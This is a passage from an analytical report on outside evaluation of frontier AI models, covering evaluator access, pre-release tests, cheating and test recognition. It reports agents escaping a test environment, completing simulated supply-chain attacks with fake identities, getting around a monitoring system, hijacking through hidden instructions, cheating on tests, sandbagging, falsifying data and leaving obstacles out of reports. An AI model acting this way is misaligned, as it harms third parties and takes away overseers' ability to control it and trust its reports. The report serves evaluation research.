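The second condition is that several organisations evaluate a range of risks and are free to report where they disagree. OpenAI has four organisations, but it focused the first phase on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The main benefit of having several organisations is that they can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, but these four will have few chances to do so because each has a different question.

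The pilot does fairly well on transparency. Apollo is allowed to describe its access, its methods and the questions it couldn't answer. The Forum also asked for prompt and unfiltered contact with company boards, and Infobae reported that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see full reports and can talk directly to the evaluators. OpenAI falls short on evidence, because Transluce's results on internal models will not be made public, whereas the signatories would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect a short list of critical interests.

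Fourth, the letter calls for protection against retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding. OpenAI's promise not to suppress facts merely because they are unfavourable protects the findings, but not the evaluator's income or its chance of another invitation. METR is less exposed than most because it is funded by donations and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Employees are more vulnerable. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The Forum's condition covers evaluators, not staff, but the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to speak even when they have permission.

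The last condition is access equal to that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI does not meet it, because Apollo has to stay within the agreed models and periods, while an employee who assesses risk can follow an unexpected clue into another team's records. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer, but they exclude model architecture, and the Forum allows exceptions only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

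Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and his organisation then accepted terms that fall short of those in the letter. Evaluators who depend on a company's consent may have to choose between limited access and none.

### The dispute over the pilot

Critics mainly compared the agreements with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had also listed protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessments.

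Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw the negotiations or the earlier investigation from inside.

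Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The article also pointed to METR's October proposal for studying unreleased models, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the proposal. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

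thezvi raised a different objection: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could find no sign of subversion in its selected models, for example, without learning whether managers had ignored a warning about another one. Even so, Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

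The reply is partly right. No standard binds the industry, and a company opening its training records for the first time has reason to start with a few people and a few questions. Transluce's planned return also makes the promise of deeper access somewhat more credible. But OpenAI could have worked out what "employee-like" meant without an industry standard, by comparing the evaluators' permissions with those of its own staff. By November it also had the Forum's letter, METR's proposal and Anthropic's working example. The critics are right that the pilot does not fulfil the pledge, though it gives outsiders more access than an ordinary API test would.

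### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which appeared shortly after the September pledges, discusses how to make the results of such access useful. The title's claim is easy to test because several evaluators had unusual access in 2026.

The Hugging Face investigators had plenty of material and little time. They were first given two days on site at OpenAI, and two further invitations brought the total to six. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The same problem could arise at Anthropic, where METR's six people have access to far more than they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic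 grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that most of their capacity will go into keeping up. He offered no measurements, but the investigators' experience at OpenAI supports his argument.

Evaluators may also see good evidence that they cannot share. For the study of 5 November, METR worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR had "unprecedented access to internal data". METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's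 text, includes its warning that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, and it would apply to almost any study of the subject. A compromise would be to let a second evaluator, or a government institute with its own confidentiality rules, examine the unredacted evidence and report whether it agrees.

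Outside evaluators produced firmer results when their access let them try something and see whether it worked. METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI's engineers can repeat the attack, so they can accept the finding without trusting the researchers' general judgement. OpenAI later said that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

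Brookings' distinction is therefore sound, but it gives companies no reason to grant less access. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey only because it knew how Anthropic had used the results, and it could not have attacked OpenAI's monitoring system from outside, however skilled its evaluators were. Under its agreement, Apollo can at least list in its reports the questions it could not assess and the statements OpenAI declined to confirm, so readers can see where its access ended.

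## What pre-release tests have found and changed

Since November 2024, outside evaluators have published results for named models that they tested before release. After such a test, the developer can repair a flaw that the testers found, add a safeguard because of a capability the model showed, or hold the model back. There are public cases of all three, but only repairs can be clearly traced to outside testers. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

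### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint result on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the release of the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic confirmed in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that both institutes had tested the model before release and that METR had assessed it separately.

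US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests in what they called a joint evaluation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the phrase "separate but complementary tests". The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. In the safeguards test, the American team used a language model to judge the answers. This saves time when there are many answers, but the judge can make mistakes, so the team described in an appendix how it had developed the judge.

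A month earlier, AISI had advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It had not settled how much effort to spend on getting the best out of each comparison model, and a new model can look like a large advance if the testers worked harder on it than on the old one. AISI had also found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not rule out skill in another.

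*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a less cautious assessment by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguards results, and used them to argue that the American institute's work was important. But customers were already using the model. The two institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024.

### Security flaws found in 2025

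A government test led OpenAI to change ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and does other computer work for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that CAISI examined the product in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

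CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. A conventional security review might have found the flaws but dismissed them, and a test of the model alone might have missed them. CAISI's team had experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents.

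CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent was only partly a pre-release test. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers had the flawed product for a time. OpenAI cites the collaboration as an example of rapid feedback that helped it resolve vulnerabilities, so the early access still helped, though only after release.

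The British institute, AISI, concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. He listed this work under vulnerabilities that AISI had "helped fix", but did not say how many the companies had fixed or whether they had done so before release.

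Some evidence suggests that safeguards improved over the same period. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The increase doesn't show how much outside testing helped, because the companies were also working on their safeguards and would probably have made some progress without AISI.

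### The supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

By 2026, outside testers were also checking whether models would attack someone without being asked. UK AISI had its own reason to do so after July, when agents in its tests acted against real people, as its *Incident Report* disclosed. It then built a simulation based on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, where the intruder slips harmful code into software that the target uses.

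OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The model can keep working on the exercise or go after outside targets that might help. Another language model simulates everything the tested model encounters, writing the response whenever it sends a command or opens a web page, so the tested model cannot reach any real system or software project.

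Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block activity such as supply-chain attacks, switched off. AISI published its main results on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. It also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

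OpenAI had published an earlier set of AISI's figures in the system card. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the later figure of 29.2% may come from a different version of the test or a different way of counting, and the difference between 12% and 29.2% is not evidence of a trend.

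The sharp fall suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks, but unclear instructions don't fully explain the rest of the behaviour. In a group of runs that AISI considered especially likely to go out of scope, Astra always discussed in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, but still often went beyond it. Astra also frequently asked for permission, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The reply was ambiguous, and a person might also have felt free to continue, but it did not authorise deceiving strangers.

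### What a simulated attack implies

A fully simulated test is better evidence of what a model will attempt than of what it can accomplish. In AISI's test, another language model wrote the software project's responses, and so determined whether the harmful code was accepted. Real maintainers might have been harder or easier to fool. But simulation let AISI run the scenario hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk.

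It is also unclear whether Astra thought the environment was real. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the environment. AISI acknowledged that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that its targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. This uncertainty also complicates the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that is better at recognising simulations could attack more often in them without being more willing to harm real people.

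A model that attacks whenever it believes the target is fake will do real damage when it is wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other developers called real parts of their environment simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation, and the evidence supports little more than that. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often customers would see an attack, because AISI chose conditions likely to bring out the behaviour and turned off filters that customers cannot turn off.

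Astra had done much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a public set of hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work and found about half as many serious violations by Astra as by Sol.

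These results can be consistent with AISI's, because a model may leave a planted system alone and still misuse what looks like an open internet connection. OpenAI noted that its test covered only two planted services and gave limited evidence about other tasks. But someone who read only OpenAI's comparisons would have concluded that Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol did. AISI found an important situation in which Astra did worse, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders design their own tests.

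### Other outside tests of Astra

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra had often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested and Apollo had little time.

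Irregular measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill. One of its tests uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, so a success means the model has found a way to attack a real product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over the comparison model on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "elite". Gray Swan, a security firm, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make Astra do something harmful. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

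OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with much stronger safeguards than before, which it attributed mainly to its own investigation and the Hugging Face attack. In the investigation, OpenAI found that Astra could build an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety rules that requires protections even for internal use.

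OpenAI therefore isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. For the public release, it extended the monitoring to customers' use of tools. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block attacks like those in the simulation, so AISI's finding may have strengthened the case for them. But there is no public evidence that the finding led OpenAI to add any particular safeguard.

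### One model shelved and the next one repaired

On 28 September, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation, or in how it reported its work to users.

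OpenAI attributed the cancellation to internal testing, and AISI's published figures concern the earlier model. AISI's simulation also measured whether a model stays within its scope, and OpenAI had known the first results for GPT-6 Astra for at least 25 days. Though nobody has shown that it did, the institute may have helped draw OpenAI's attention to the problem.

The cancellation is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. It is harder to judge how strict the tests were, because Jain gave no figures. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that this version was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults Jain had named. Without a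 published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra had less of this fault than the cancelled model or whether OpenAI decided to accept it.

The clearest case of a developer acting on an outside finding before release involves the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several versions with different safeguards. The public version has two layers of protection against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers block them if it doesn't. SecureBio tested the model with the classifiers off to see how well the model's refusals worked alone.

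One set of SecureBio's tasks tests whether an agent will help someone get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With their classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused all requests for this help, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but a user could have applied the same help to the original sequence.

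SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one with the classifiers off refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Because the same team ran the same test before and after the update, this is strong evidence of a repair, though it doesn't show that the repair covers other kinds of request. Every version with the full public safeguards had already refused these requests, so the repair restored a second line of defence.

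SecureBio's measurements of the model's knowledge were less surprising. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert comparison group, which scored 21.6%. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some other biology tests. If SecureBio had tested only the model's knowledge, it would have reported modest progress and missed the problem with the refusals.

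### How often each effect appears

The table counts the documented cases described above. It is a minimum, because developers may have made other changes without announcing them.

| Effect | Documented cases | What prompted the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw repaired | 3: ChatGPT Agent; OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards; GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals | Outside tests by CAISI, AISI and SecureBio |
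| Safeguard added | 2: GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's own investigation and the Hugging Face attack for the first; unclear for the second |
| Release held back | 1: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests |

Of the three repairs, only SecureBio's was clearly made after an outside test and before a release. The second row is uncertain because several things happened at once. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said, according to TRT Haber, that the model launched with stricter cyber safeguards and an extra security review for wider access. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusals after the model became easier to jailbreak, but the company has not attributed either change to AISI.

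We would expect this pattern when testing is voluntary. If an outsider finds a specific flaw, the developer's engineers can fix it in days at little cost. A test of capability seldom gives them anything to fix, because a high score is not a fault. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's use of 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. A strong result on such tasks can persuade a developer to add safeguards, but the developer has usually measured the same skill itself. To hold back a release, it has to give up income based on an overall judgement, and it is more likely to trust its own staff to make that judgement.

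Outside testers can also report something worrying without stopping a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes tests by AISI and by Apollo, which looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Callahan (2026) wrote in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo, METR and AISI had all found evidence that the model reasoned about its tests and concealed its behaviour, and that the American government cleared it regardless. The article is trade-press commentary, and clearing the model may have been reasonable if the government thought the remaining safeguards were adequate.

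Some results matter more to people outside the company. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. OpenAI had already released both Astra models. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, warning that any from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Help Net Security reported that the range had no security team watching it, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

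### What the public record leaves out

Many tests never lead to a public report. UK AISI had done several pre-release tests by October 2024, but the first entry for a named model in its list of publications is the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. After the o1 test in December 2024, no entry names a pre-release model until November 2025, when the institute described its work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. During that time, developers published some findings from outside testers in their own documents. Nobody can calculate from the public record how often a test finds a serious problem, because the total number of tests and their results are unknown.

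Because some tests are unpublished, the three documented repairs could understate or overstate what outside testing achieves. Companies may have repaired many other flaws without disclosing them, or most tests may have found little and changed nothing. Successful repairs are probably overrepresented in published accounts, since evaluators and developers both like to publicise flaws they found and fixed together.

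It is also hard to know what would have happened without the outside tests. Developers run their own tests in the same weeks, and none releases a second copy of the model without outside testing for comparison. OpenAI might have noticed on its own that GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing requests about DNA screening. Developers could make this easier to judge by giving evaluators a sealed list of known faults at the start of a test. The evaluators could open the list after reporting their findings to see which were new to the developer.

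Finally, developers choose much of what the public sees. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It does include unflattering ones, such as AISI's supply-chain result, which appeared in the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release. But the card gave AISI's figures only for Astra. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed that Astra was worse in this respect, appeared in AISI's own account. AISI may not have finished the comparison by the release date, but readers could learn of it only because the institute was free to publish separately.

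## Experiments on whether test results can be trusted

A test score depends partly on choices the evaluators make, such as how long an agent may work and what counts as a success. In 2026 several teams varied these choices and measured how much the scores changed. Others studied whether models recognise that they are being tested and act differently because of it. Many of the models in these experiments had already been released, but pre-release testers use the same methods and can make the same errors.

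### Computing budgets

Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use because long runs cost money. Until late 2025 the caps made little difference because most models got stuck early. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action by the agent. AISI also gave the agents a tool that condensed earlier parts of a run so they could keep track of more work than fits in a model's memory, and Irregular did something similar.

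With larger token budgets, older and newer models both solved more tasks, but the newer ones gained more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. The experiments included enough runs to show the effect but too few to give precise success rates.

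A low token cap leads to an underestimate of what a model can do. Let S(t) be the share of runs that have found the flag after using t tokens. S(t) can't fall as t grows, because a run that has found the flag still counts as a success at every higher t. If evaluators stop every run at 10 million tokens, they report S(10 million) and count a run that would have succeeded at 12 million as a failure. When S(t) is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

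The cap also affects long tasks much more than short ones, because they need far more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks from AISI and 211 software tasks from METR. A task that takes a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

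This changes a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months, for example, to five. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token cap when it estimated in February 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

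McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tasks from five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts the harness reported whether the model's submitted answers were right, and in the other five it only acknowledged them. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual published level to the new cap. Because the budgets rose by very different factors, the last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

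| Benchmark | Subject | Change in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
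| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The token budget on TerminalBench changed little, which may explain why scores seemed insensitive to it. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget produced almost no improvement. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

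McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, which inflates results when the model has no feedback to identify that answer. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered results on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 9.3 points without it. This is less of a problem for hacking tests, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

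A curve can also level off for different reasons. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported no plateau for any of seven models as their budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues looked at "The Last Ones" with a newer set of five models and found that the curves for the oldest and newest had both levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its skill, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

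AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A criminal could easily afford that, so a test with a much lower token cap is a poor model of a real attacker. Evaluators pay more in total because they run many tasks and attempt each one several times. To choose a budget, Irregular suggested dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is very high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the agent spends extra tokens on runs that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for routine measurement, but a wealthy attacker might pay far more per success.

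### Experiments on elicitation

Besides giving a model a larger budget, evaluators can use other elicitation techniques, such as having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. If one team finds such a technique and another doesn't, they could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

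Under the protocol, researchers first establish a baseline to measure how much a technique adds. Before the main experiment, they run a small pilot and decide how to analyse the results. They check whether the agent is failing for a trivial reason, such as misusing a tool. They also record techniques that didn't work, which saves colleagues from trying them again and makes it harder to report only those that succeeded by chance.

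The protocol makes experiments easier to compare and repeat, though AISI still describes elicitation as partly a craft. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and presented their results as a lower bound. A criminal may achieve less than that, since attackers differ in skill and money. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to find out what different kinds of attacker could achieve.

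### Cheating

Low caps and weak elicitation make a model look less capable than it is, while cheating can make it look more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The label doesn't imply an intent to deceive. In a hacking test, the difference between cheating and doing the task as intended can be small, since the agent is supposed to break into some machines and leave others alone.

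AISI looked for cheating in five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, and found it in all of them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports a sample of 475 runs per model. AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and flag attempts to cheat, after checking that model against examples people had found by hand. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't targets, and probed the test software for the answer. The rates include failed attempts, and they are lower bounds because the language model checking the runs may have missed some cases.

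More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI took as a sign that training details matter as well as ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tended weakly to exploit loopholes more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied considerably in size between models. Evaluators who let an agent reason for longer may therefore measure its ability better but also see more cheating.

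When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. It often didn't mention the forbidden action, and sometimes a model considered whether the action would be cheating and then went ahead.

### How to score a run in which the model cheated

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It solves the task honestly in 40 runs, cheats to get the answer in 30, and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 57% (40 out of 70) if they leave them out, and 70% if they count them as successes.

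Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them. The model's honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and these runs alone can't narrow the range.

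The choice can matter even more for a time horizon. Say that half of the 100 runs were on short tasks and half on long ones, and that the model cheated mainly on the long ones:

| Tasks | Honest solves | Cheats | Failures | Cheats as failures | Cheats left out | Cheats as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short (50 runs) | 35 | 5 | 10 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Long (50 runs) | 5 | 25 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 60% |

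Under the first two methods, the model's 50% time horizon falls between the lengths of the short and long tasks. Under the third, its success rate exceeds 50% even on the long tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the test and the evaluators can only extrapolate.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test contains over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. On METR's standard harness, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

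| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The instructions may also have affected the result, because METR believes the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

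METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a test fails, but it is weaker evidence than a successful measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores and the trend can't be used to tell whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions as a result, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

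Rerunning a task with the loophole closed gives better evidence than any scoring rule. Anthropic did this for some of its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after a review of Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11 answers that a group of agents had reached in unintended ways. With the leaked solutions blocked, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction could be much larger on a test where the model cheats more often or can't solve the tasks any other way.

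### Whether a model recognises a test

Even an honest run with a generous budget may not show how a model behaves with customers, because the model may act differently when it believes it is being tested. This belief, whether right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. Researchers look for it by asking a model to tell tests from real use, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

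In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors.

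In an earlier benchmark from 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The agent score is more worrying for sandbox testing, because most of that testing involves agents. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because they used different transcripts and questions.

Such scores also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as real. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, though it should have explained none. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. A small difference in published scores therefore doesn't show that one model is more aware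 than another.

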